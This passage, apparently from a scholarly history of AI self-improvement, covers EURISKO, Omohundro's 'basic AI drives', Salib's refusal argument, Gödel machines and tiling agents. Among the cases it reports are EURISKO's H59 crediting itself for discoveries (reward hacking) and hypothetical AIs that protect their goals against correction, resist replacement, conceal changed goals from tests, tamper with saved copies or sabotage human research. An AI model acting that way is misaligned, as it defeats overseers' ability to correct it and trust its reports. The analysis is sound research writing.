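The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. They included one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, one against generalising the quick test, and one against changing the main connective in any slot. Most were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

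A failed edit had thus improved how the program made later edits, which is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. The gain was modest because a prohibition prevents wasted effort but doesn't suggest anything better to try.

### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they could not see why it was so good. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to its list of discoverers.

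EURISKO's formal objective was to favour heuristics credited with valuable discoveries, and H59 satisfied it almost perfectly by adding its name to conjectures that had already been made. Lenat intended to favour heuristics that helped to make discoveries, and adding a name afterwards did not help. This is an early case of reward hacking, which language-model agents have since shown too. No intent to cheat was needed, because EURISKO produced many rules and kept the ones with high scores, so a rule that happened to raise its own score was likely to survive.

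Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and so would have had access to any safeguard he put there. In the end he set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Turing's comparison with a constitution had left open how much of a self-changing machine should stay fixed. Lenat's experience suggests that the part that keeps the score should, at least if the machine can otherwise edit whatever it likes. (Another rule, which held that all heuristics written by the machine were terrible and should go, needed no safeguard. EURISKO chose it as one of the first to delete.)

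Protecting a score from tampering doesn't make it measure the right thing. Lenat also used EURISKO to design fleets for a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO could not change the tournament's rules, but it found loopholes in them. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship fought on as before.

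Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat wanted to win, so using loopholes in the rules was consistent with his intent. The organisers presumably wanted a contest between plausible navies, so from their point of view EURISKO had exploited their rules much as H59 had exploited Lenat's.

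In the fleet task, EURISKO also changed its methods to serve another goal, designing a fleet. After each simulated battle, it compared the two fleets, wrote general rules that would have favoured the winner, and used the rules that passed testing to guide its next designs. Lenat had built this process into the program, so EURISKO did not have to infer from the order to design a fleet that better rules would be useful.

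Lenat helped the program do this. About every twelve hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked, so his judgement played a large part in deciding which heuristics were kept. He credited about 60% of the first victory to himself and 40% to the program, and said that neither could have won without the other.

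### Why the improvements ran out

EURISKO never managed to improve its own control code, the loop that chose topics, tasks and heuristics. Lenat had stored this loop as units so that the program could rewrite it, but the attempts always produced bugs. Edits to other parts of its code were slightly more successful. In Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ checks, usually faster, whether they are the very same object. EURISKO found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried swapping one for the other in its own code. Replacing EQUAL with EQ mostly caused bugs, and the reverse was mostly useless, but a few of the changes were improvements.

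Lenat concluded that a large program is carefully engineered and in a kind of unstable equilibrium, so a random change will probably break it. This made AM's earlier success seem puzzling, because AM had also worked by altering pieces of Lisp. He attributed that success to a lucky choice of subject.

AM defined a concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. For example, the definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that all its elements were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, a small change to one useful definition often produced another.

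But AM built new concepts out of old ones, and as their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of change rarely produced anything useful. If each line of a definition could take ten forms, a three-line definition would have a thousand versions, and a sixty-line one would have 10⁶⁰. A search would keep finding useful versions at the same rate only if their number grew just as fast. In terms of Good's argument, each discovery added to what AM knew but also made the next discovery harder.

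Lenat first tried to get new heuristics by applying AM's methods to the heuristics themselves, and the results were terrible. Each heuristic had just two main slots, IF and THEN, and some of these held more than a page of code. He and his colleagues gradually replaced them with many narrower slots. For example, many heuristics ended by printing something, so they created a slot for that. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same methods began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics.

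In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's ultimate limit to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), they argued that devising a suitable representation as a program goes along is as serious a bottleneck as getting knowledge into it from people. A program that keeps discovering things must therefore keep revising the language in which it describes them. EURISKO did some of this revision, and on average it needed one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

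Finding new heuristics was not enough to keep EURISKO making progress in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts there and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of those heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that too many great minds had already searched the field, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

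This account of representation is persuasive, but it rests on thin evidence. Lenat admitted that it was circular to explain the two programs by lessons he had drawn from them, and that only new tasks could test those lessons. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance were somewhat obscure, which made the work hard to build on. Still, most AI researchers of the time never tried to explain why their programs had stalled. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had led to no generation of automated super-mathematicians, but he called Lenat's attempt to find out why something of a novelty in the field.

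### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007 such failures had led many researchers to dismiss the idea of a machine that could keep improving itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, agreed that many learning machines had stalled at a disappointing level. He said that AM and EURISKO were the most frequently cited examples, even though they had come closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. He asked whether every possible machine would stall too.

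Hall used the word "universality" for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Being able to build its equal is not enough for a program to reach that level. If people can make a machine as intelligent as a person, that machine can presumably make another like itself, but later machines may never be more intelligent than the first. Greater speed does not guarantee unlimited improvement either, because a faster machine may only reach the same limit sooner.

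The case for calling this a fallacy drew on animals and the nature of learning, as well as the record of failed programs. Many animals learn, but a chimpanzee will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and people do not show runaway self-improvement either. Every learner also needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lets it go beyond the examples it has seen. A strong bias speeds up learning but limits what the learner can learn, while a weak one leaves it too much to search through.

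Hall thought these arguments generalised from brains and programs below the critical level. Evolution faced the same problem as AM, since each new structure enlarges the space of possible next ones, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. It evidently has some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might be able to copy. Hall also drew on the work of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who had described a method of prediction that provably finds any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to ever better approximations, and so no theorem that would limit machines to a fixed level.

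The argument Hall found most compelling was based on the scientific community. An individual scientist has a limited memory, grows old, and may cling to a bad theory for life. But the community as a whole has no apparent limit on what it can learn, because people with different biases try different approaches, and some of those approaches eventually fit the facts. Hall reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence, they could build one that emulated the whole community.

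This argument is a good reply to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible in principle. It is weaker as evidence that a machine could improve its own design, because scientists have greatly expanded human knowledge without redesigning the brain. Science has also grown by recruiting more people and spending more money, so its progress doesn't show what a fixed group could achieve by improving its methods alone. The argument also assumes human-level AI from the start, which is far more than Lenat had.

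Hall's argument also shows a weakness in Good's definition. Good compared his machine with any one man, but communities design computers. A machine could far surpass any individual engineer and still be worse at designing its successor than the industry that produced it. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower than some writers feared.

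One of his other reasons for calm has not held up. Automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI in 2007, and he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. By 2026 language models were writing most of the new code at one of the companies that make them. The need for a community may last longer as an obstacle. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, but the copies share its training and probably most of its biases, so they may all get stuck in the same place.

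## Whether self-improvement follows from an order that does not mention it, 2001 to 2026

Hall asked whether a machine could go on improving itself without limit. A separate question is whether a machine with some other job would start improving itself at all. Designers can avoid that question by making self-improvement the job. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the year before, described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand its own code, improve it, and use the improved version to improve it again. A seed AI could start well below human ability in most subjects if it could program well enough to take the first steps. It would need no further motive to rewrite itself, because its makers had built it to do so.

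The teacher might instead ask the mathematics agent only to prove a particular theorem, without mentioning its code. Would the agent still rewrite itself, even though nobody built it to do so?

### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, whatever their goals. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

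The argument starts with a system that has a goal, can foresee the consequences of its actions, and takes the actions it expects to serve the goal best. One possible action is to alter its own software or hardware. Omohundro (2008) granted that some alterations would be very damaging. But others would help the system reach its goal more effectively for as long as it exists, whereas a clever chess move helps only in that game. The system therefore has good reason to look for helpful changes and make them. To find them it needs an accurate model of itself, so it also has reason to study how it works.

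These steps do not depend on what the goal is. Omohundro's favourite example, which he described at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, was a robot that cares only about chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he also explained why he thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. If designers lock the robot out of its machine code, the lock is another obstacle to playing better chess. If they give it an aversion to editing itself, it may build a second agent to do the computations it cannot do, or add a layer of software on top of its basic code and edit that layer. But these workarounds arise only if the designers ruled out one narrow act. A robot whose goals also counted against improvement by any other route would have no reason to look for one, though it would be hard for designers to describe every route in advance.

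Omohundro also called self-improvement a force of nature, and mentioned that people spend $8 billion a year on improving themselves. That spending is weak support for his claim, because most of those people are trying to eat better or worry less, and few would let anyone rewire their brains.

A self-improving system would have to be careful, because changing its goal would be disastrous by the standards of its current one. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation gives it the goal of burning them. He concluded that such systems would first work out their exact goals and then protect them. Mathematicians have since tried to prove when an agent would keep its goal through a rewrite. The pattern has exceptions, because a few goals conflict directly with self-improvement. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible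 and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

### When a change repays its cost

The argument relies largely on the claim that the benefits of a self-change last forever. But the agent works on the theorem for only a limited time, and changing itself uses up some of that time.

Suppose the agent has H hours for the task. A change to itself would take c hours and then multiply its rate of work by g. If it carries on as before, it does H hours' worth of work. If it makes the change, it has H − c hours left, each worth g of the old ones. The change pays if

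(H − c)g > H

If a change takes 20 hours, an agent with 100 hours has 80 left afterwards, so it gets more done only if g, the factor by which the change speeds it up, exceeds 100/80, or 1.25. An agent with 25 hours has five left, so g must exceed 5. An agent with 20 hours or less has no time left to use the improvement.

Changes can also go wrong. If there is a probability p that the change ruins everything, so that the agent does no useful work afterwards, the change pays on average only if

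(1 − p)(H − c)g > H

A 10% risk raises the threshold for the agent with 100 hours from 1.25 to about 1.39. For a 20-hour change, g must exceed these values:

| Time for the task | No risk of ruin | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 5.00 | 5.56 | 10.00 |
| 100 hours | 1.25 | 1.39 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 hours | 1.02 | 1.13 | 2.04 |

With no risk, the threshold approaches 1 as the task gets longer. This is Omohundro's case, in which almost any improvement is worth having. With risk, the threshold has a minimum above 1, however long the task is. At a 10% risk, g must always exceed about 1.11, so the agent should turn down a change that makes it 10% faster.

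The formula overstates the value of self-change in three ways. It compares the change only with carrying on as before, although the agent might do better by running a second copy of an existing program or asking the teacher for a hint. It counts extra work as always valuable, but if the agent can already finish the proof in 60 of its 100 hours, doubling its speed gains nothing unless somebody wants the proof sooner. It also treats g as known in advance, whereas EURISKO had to write and try its broader version of a rule to establish that it was useless.

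Omohundro's argument is therefore strong for a goal that can never be completed, such as playing as much good chess as possible, and weak for an order that an agent can carry out in an afternoon. Many orders fall between the two. "Prove this theorem," for example, sets no deadline, and if the theorem is hard enough, the agent may have good reason to spend the first month improving its own code.

### Steps that nobody ordered

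A participant in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, asked why a machine would do what it had not been told to do. A crude machine can often follow only one path, but an intelligent one can follow countless paths and has to choose. The participant saw no reason for it to choose self-improvement unless somebody had made that an explicit goal. This objection resembles Lovelace's but concerns motive, so someone could raise it while accepting that machines do many things their makers never foresaw.

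Another participant replied that planning means working out instrumental steps on one's own. Even a chess program makes moves that nobody told it to make, because they help it win. The first participant answered that a machine that could judge which steps are useful would be extremely hard to build, and that anyone who built one would probably know enough to limit what it did. The other objected that this amounted to saying AIs are hard to build.

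The reply about planning seems right. An agent that took only the steps on somebody's list would be useless for proving theorems, since anyone who could write the list would already have the proof. The hope that the builders would also know how to set limits looks weaker now than it might have then. Engineers got language models to plan by training them on huge amounts of text, without first working out what planning consists of, so they never had to acquire the knowledge they were supposed to use to set the limits.

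*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues, however, that Omohundro's scenario is impossible by definition. In its account, people define the space of possibilities that an algorithm searches, and the algorithm's goal has meaning only within that space. A chess program's space consists of positions and legal moves, so even its unprompted moves are all chess moves. More computing power lets the program search further ahead, but the search never includes stealing a computer, because that is not a legal move.

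The post says the reply that designers might give the program a wider space begs the question. It argues that if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, it would be unsurprising for the drone to kill its opponent.

This objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, and it is a fair complaint about some of Omohundro's more sweeping remarks. But the drone example supports his argument. His robot could model the world and act in it, so its space of possible actions was already wide. The same is true of a language-model agent that can type commands into a computer. Its designers allow any text the computer will accept, including commands that edit the agent's own files, so they don't have to add self-modification as a separate action.

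A narrow set of moves does not guarantee narrow effects either. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which programs learning to play video games were penalized whenever they died. Some of them found complicated sequences of ordinary moves that crashed the game just before they would have lost. The designers had defined which moves the programs could make, but they had not worked out everything those moves could do in combination.

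### Improvement as a service

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that AI might improve AI very quickly, but he doubted that self-improving agents would do it. He argued that engineers could automate the tasks of AI research one by one with specialised systems. One system might propose designs and another test them, each providing a service that people order. The technology as a whole would improve faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler thought that agents able to transform themselves would become less useful even as they became easier to build, because by then the services would already supply whatever people wanted from such agents.

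The threshold calculation gives some support to this. An agent with a 25-hour job should reject a change that takes 20 hours and doubles its speed. But if a company has a thousand customers with 25-hour jobs, it can spend the 20 hours once for all of them. It then has 25,000 hours of work to speed up, so the change saves time if the speedup factor g exceeds 1.0008. The company therefore has good reason to order an improvement that none of its agents has reason to make, and an engineer or a separate program can carry it out. Much self-improvement that looks worthwhile in the abstract is worthwhile only to someone who can spread the time it takes over many jobs.

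Drexler acknowledged that his picture is partly a recommendation, which people may not follow. Researchers have since built agents that edit their own scaffolds and weights, although a separate program could have made at least some of the same edits. His report also lists the risk that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent. The picture is mainly about what people have reason to build, but an agent that already has a long task and permission to write to its own files still has reason to use that permission, even if a better arrangement exists elsewhere.

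### Understanding the intent

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that an agent that became more intelligent by changing itself would use this ability to correct any mismatch between its instruction and what people wanted. The title refers to a well-known scenario in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward.

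Loosemore thought the scenario contradicted itself. An intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail, since its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. When its programmers tell it that the drip is nothing like what they meant, it has excellent evidence of such a failure. To go ahead, it would have to treat its conclusion as infallible while knowing that it is not. Loosemore expected any machine with this flaw to notice it and redesign itself. The new design would weigh as much context as possible and keep the code that checks plans with the programmers in its most secure place. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version he posted on LessWrong, says more cautiously that the machine would make itself "(probably) safer".

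Omohundro and Loosemore both predicted that a machine would rewrite itself without being told to. Omohundro expected it to protect its goal and improve everything else, but Loosemore, who completely rejected Omohundro's account of AI drives, expected it to repair the goal.

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier article of Loosemore's in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant, perhaps better than they did themselves. But he argued that the machine's goal is separate from its understanding of the world, and that programmers have to write the goal into the seed, the first and least capable version, before the machine understands much. Adding an instruction to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what friendliness is would not solve this. The programmers would have to write that instruction in code too, using whatever signs of friendliness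 they could think of, and any mistake in those signs would guide every later change.

This weakens Loosemore's charge of contradiction, because either of two different mistakes could lead to the drip. If the machine believed its programmers wanted the drip, that belief would be false, and their protests should correct it. But if its goal is the amount of pleasure, the protests are not evidence against its belief that the drip would produce the most pleasure. A reply headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* draws this distinction, arguing that the machine would listen to the protests and understand them, but that nobody had programmed it to want what the programmers wanted.

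Loosemore has a better point about the checking code. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check with people before acting would rewire them before it had checked. The machine cannot satisfy a rule to check first by producing more approval later, as it could if approval were a quantity to maximise. But this helps only if the designers get the rule into the machine and the machine keeps it when it rewrites itself, so Loosemore still needs the designers to succeed at what Bensinger said was hard.

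Bensinger's reply also has a weakness, because he pictured programmers writing a goal by hand, and engineers do not make language models that way. They train them on human writing and then reward them for doing what people meant. One participant in the debate over his essay pointed out that if an AI answered a request for a sweater by knitting the smallest one possible, developers would scrap it long before it became powerful. Training may thus teach a system both to understand intent and to act on it. Another participant replied that the system might learn only to avoid whatever made people complain, and that it would look just as helpful until it could stop them from complaining. Nobody can tell by argument alone which of these a given model has learned.

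The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took up Loosemore's hope again. Its page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* answers that an AI will fix what it regards as flaws. It gives drug addiction as an example of self-modification that reinforces itself, in which someone takes a first step by mistake and then no longer wants to turn back. The site also reports that ChatGPT, when asked in the summer of 2025 how it would like to be different, said it would like to remember conversations better and grasp ambiguity and emotion. The site gives this little weight, since language models will also say that they are hungry.

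### A reason to refuse

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that if people should fear building a machine more capable than themselves because its goals may differ from theirs, then a machine should fear building one more capable than itself for the same reason. He concluded that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to.

In Salib's main example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The new machine starts dismantling the old one's hardware, which is made of steel, and defends itself when the old machine tries to stop it. Giving the new machine a copy of the old one's objective may not help, because if that objective rewards each machine for the clips it makes itself, the two are rivals. They could share a single objective that counts every clip, or the old machine could retrain itself instead of building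 another, but Salib thought both arrangements would also fail because of what researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. Salib describes a program that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. In the same way, a machine rewarded for making clips might come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. It would make more clips, but by the first machine's values it would be wasting metal. To prevent this, the first machine would have to find its own learned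 goal among billions of weights and copy it into the successor, which nobody knows how to do.

Salib then asked whether a machine would recognise the danger in time. He argued that machines would probably become able to see the risk first, then to improve themselves, and only later to give an improved version the right goals. Most people can follow the argument that a stronger AI might have different goals, few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals. He predicted that progress would level off at about human ability, at least if the decision were left to the machines. They might also cooperate to hold back AI progress, he wrote, even by sabotaging human research.

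The argument depends less on survival than the story about steel suggests. For a machine whose only goal is to make clips, survival is a means of making more of them. Salib accepts that such a machine might willingly let a successor replace it if the successor shared its goals perfectly. The danger is that the goal will be lost, and this is the risk of ruin, p, in the threshold calculation. Salib argues that p is large, which does not refute Omohundro.

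A large p may not be enough to stop a machine with an unlimited goal. If the 20-hour change would make the agent with 100 hours a thousand times as productive, it raises the agent's expected output even with a 99.8% chance of ruin, unless a hostile successor would also undo work already done. A cautious machine might still refuse such a gamble, but then its caution is what stops it, and the source of that caution needs explaining. Salib's conclusion is much safer when the goal is modest, because a machine that needs only one proof gains little from becoming a thousand times faster, though such a machine had little reason to improve itself anyway.

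Refusing may not protect the machine either. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. A machine that expects to be replaced by a successor designed by people may prefer one it has designed itself.

Salib says his argument depends on whether the goals continue, not on whether the later system is "really" the same one. That works for a goal such as having as many clips as possible, but less well for the goals he considers most likely, which refer to the machine itself, such as bending as much metal as it can. Whether a retrained machine's bending counts toward that goal depends on what "itself" covers. Hao and Ho's models resisted new weights far more once they had learned to identify with the old ones, which suggests that training can change what "itself" covers. If models would make the same choices about real edits, developers could produce or remove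 the refusal Salib predicts without changing how dangerous the successor is.

One reader of the forum version of Salib's paper argued that a machine could start with upgrades that seem safe, such as faster hardware or a built-in calculator, and use what it gained to prove that deeper changes were safe. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but he thought they were also less likely to transform what the machine could do. His concession is significant because adding a calculator to an agent's scaffold is also self-modification, so a machine that followed Salib's advice exactly could still change itself a good deal.

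Another reader suggested that the machine could change itself in small steps, test each one and go back to a saved copy if its goals had moved. Salib answered that the new version would want to keep its new goals and would not agree to go back. But nobody needs its agreement if the old version or a person holds the copy and decides which version runs, as Lenat did when he put part of EURISKO out of the program's reach. The weak point is the test, because a more capable version might conceal that its goals had changed. It might also get at the saved copy.

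Salib's weakest assumption is that machines will recognise the danger. He treats understanding the risk as a requirement for self-improvement, since a machine must know that it has goals before it can deliberately serve them better. EURISKO improved some of its own rules without knowing that it had goals. Salib excludes such systems from his definition, but they can still change themselves. He also cites GPT-4's ability to explain the danger as evidence that machines will recognise it. Bensinger's distinction applies here too, because a model can explain a risk fluently and then write the training code its user asked for. Claude already writes code that helps to improve Claude. This does not disprove Salib's prediction, which was about what machines would do if left to decide, but it suggests that for now the orders people give matter more than what machines would choose.

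### When the order names intelligence

If the teacher tells the agent to become more intelligent, the agent no longer needs to reason from some other goal to changing its own code, because changing itself is one of the plain meanings of the order. The LessWrong participant who doubted that a machine would improve itself without an explicit goal would have no objection, since this order states one. Omohundro's argument is still relevant to what else the agent might do to carry out the order, such as acquiring more computers.

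The time a change takes also matters less. When the teacher wanted a proof, 20 hours spent on the agent's code left 20 fewer for the proof, but now those hours are the work she ordered. If the agent has 25 hours and she will judge what it can do at the end, a change that fits into that time is worth making whenever (1 − p)g > 1. At a 10% risk of ruin, g must exceed 1.11. When the agent's job was the theorem, the same change had to make it more than 5.56 times as fast. Small improvements that would have been a waste of time are now worth making, and the agent can make several in a row.

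A proof also ends, whereas the order to become more intelligent doesn't specify when the agent has done enough. The agent will therefore stop only when it runs out of time or money, when its changes stop passing the acceptance test, or when somebody tells it to. It can instead carry out the order by trying harder or building a separate system, and it will have to if it cannot write to its own files. But a person who gives this order will probably also give the agent write access.

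Salib's reason for refusing may also disappear. A machine that cares about bending metal has a reason not to build a successor that prefers casting, but a machine whose only goal is to make the next version more intelligent has no reason to object to a more intelligent successor with strange new interests. An agent with other goals from its training may still hesitate, and one that has learned to act on what people mean may ask the teacher what she wants the intelligence for. If it doesn't ask, she won't benefit from its efforts to protect its goal, which Omohundro expected of any self-improving system. It could keep the goal of becoming more intelligent through a hundred rewrites and stop explaining algebra to her class.

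## Mathematical accounts of agents that may rewrite themselves, 2003 to 2021

Omohundro argued, without a mathematical proof, that self-improving systems would protect their goals. A few years earlier, in *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003) had designed on paper a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

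The person gives this machine its instruction as a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and the machine then needs no further input from them. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction is to settle as quickly as possible whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formula is 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes to produce and verify a proof.

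### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other part searches for proofs. Its proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's storage, what actions cost, what people know about the environment, what the storage held at the start, and the utility function. Since the storage holds the program, these axioms give the machine a full description of itself. Schmidhuber saw nothing circular in this, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

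The proof searcher looks for a candidate program that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. The proof must end in a theorem of this form:

u(run the candidate at time t₁) > u(carry on as before at time t₁)

Here u is the utility the machine can expect from then on. The theorem specifies a time because the search takes time, and a rewrite that would have been worthwhile an hour ago may not be now. If the searcher finds the proof before t₁, the machine runs the candidate.

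The candidate may then overwrite the whole program and everything else in storage except a few places the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the latest input. The rule built into the hardware stays fixed, as in Turing's learning machine.

Lenat had to put part of EURISKO out of the program's reach, but Schmidhuber let the machine rewrite even its proof searcher. He could do so because the old searcher must first prove that switching to a new one is better than keeping the old. The theorem compares all the consequences of each choice, including any later rewrites the new searcher would allow. A careless searcher that let harmful rewrites through would lower the expected utility of switching, and the proof would fail. Leaving the searcher open to change also allows the machine to speed it up. In an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine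 might even delete its searcher to save time.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", provided that its axioms are consistent. Carrying on as before includes continuing to search, so its value already accounts for any better rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting for one were worth more, the theorem would be false and the machine could not prove it. "Globally optimal" therefore means only that the rewrite is worth more than waiting for this particular searcher to find something else, judged by this formula and these axioms. A machine with a better searcher might have found a much better rewrite.

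The result also gives no useful limit on how long the first rewrite will take. Schmidhuber's searcher tries small programs that produce proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. Suppose these programs are written with ten possible instructions, and the shortest one that finds a useful proof is 20 instructions long. Its share is one part in 10²⁰, so a computer that performs a billion steps a second could need about 3,000 years to run each step of that program. Computer scientists still call such a search optimal in one sense, because this factor stays the same as the problems get harder. The machine could remove much of the delay by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to use the original, slow searcher to find that rewrite.

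Some good rewrites will have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and the Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replied that people could not do much with such improvements either. This is unconvincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes that they have tested but not proved. The later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing for this reason.

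### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A machine that acts on proofs has a further problem when its successor will also act on proofs. It has to show that the successor's proofs will lead to good actions, but it cannot examine each action in advance, because it would have little need for a more capable successor whose every action it could predict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem using what they called tiling agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced their draft in 2013, after Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano had helped refine the work at two workshops.

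Suppose an agent takes an action only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule. It would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

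The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It has relied on the second step for every action it has taken, but the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ.

This follows from Gödel's second theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

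Here φ is a statement such as "this action is safe". The agent can use the second step for a given action only if T proves directly that the action is safe, so the general argument gains it nothing. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle and describes it as a failure of trust between agents that have the same axioms. It differs from the Gödel machine's inability to use improvements that have no proof, because here the agent cannot justify even an exact copy of itself by the most natural argument. Giving the agent less memory and time does not remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited resources.

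The obstacle probably affects the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if acting on them does good, and to show that, the machine seems to need to establish that whatever it can prove is true. Schmidhuber could assume that the axioms were consistent when he proved his theorem about the machine, but the machine cannot prove this from those axioms. It can still approve a rewrite whose consequences it can trace directly, such as one that makes it stop searching and press a lever that gives it reward.

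One partial remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. If T₁ is T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true, an agent that reasons in T₁ can trust a successor that reasons in T. An agent that starts ten levels above T can approve ten generations in this way, but each will have weaker mathematics than its maker, which is a drawback for an agent meant to improve itself. Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of sound systems in which each proves that the next is consistent, so the series of successively weaker systems need not end.

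An agent that trusts its successor too much can fail in a different way. Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that has to press a button once, at any time. If it can rely completely on its successor to press the button, it may leave the task to the successor, which leaves it to the next one, and none of them ever presses it.

Another approach is to stop requiring certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The obstacle also does not apply directly to language-model agents, because they don't choose their actions by formal proof, but that does not ensure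 that their successors will be trustworthy.

### Three ways to judge a changed future

An agent that does not need proof before changing itself can compare the utility it expects with and without the change. If the change would alter its utility function, the result may depend on whether it uses the old function or the new one for the comparison. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that choose both an action and their next utility function at every step. They showed that the outcome depends on how the agent values the future.

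A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts that changing itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that a new one will make it act differently.

Suppose the teacher's agent has a function that scores how well her class understands algebra, from 0 to 1. If it keeps this function, it can expect a score of 0.6. If it instead installed a function that gives every outcome a score of 1, it would have no reason to help the class, and the class's understanding would score only 0.1 by the old function.

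| Agent | Value it gives to keeping the function | Value it gives to switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1.0 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps it |

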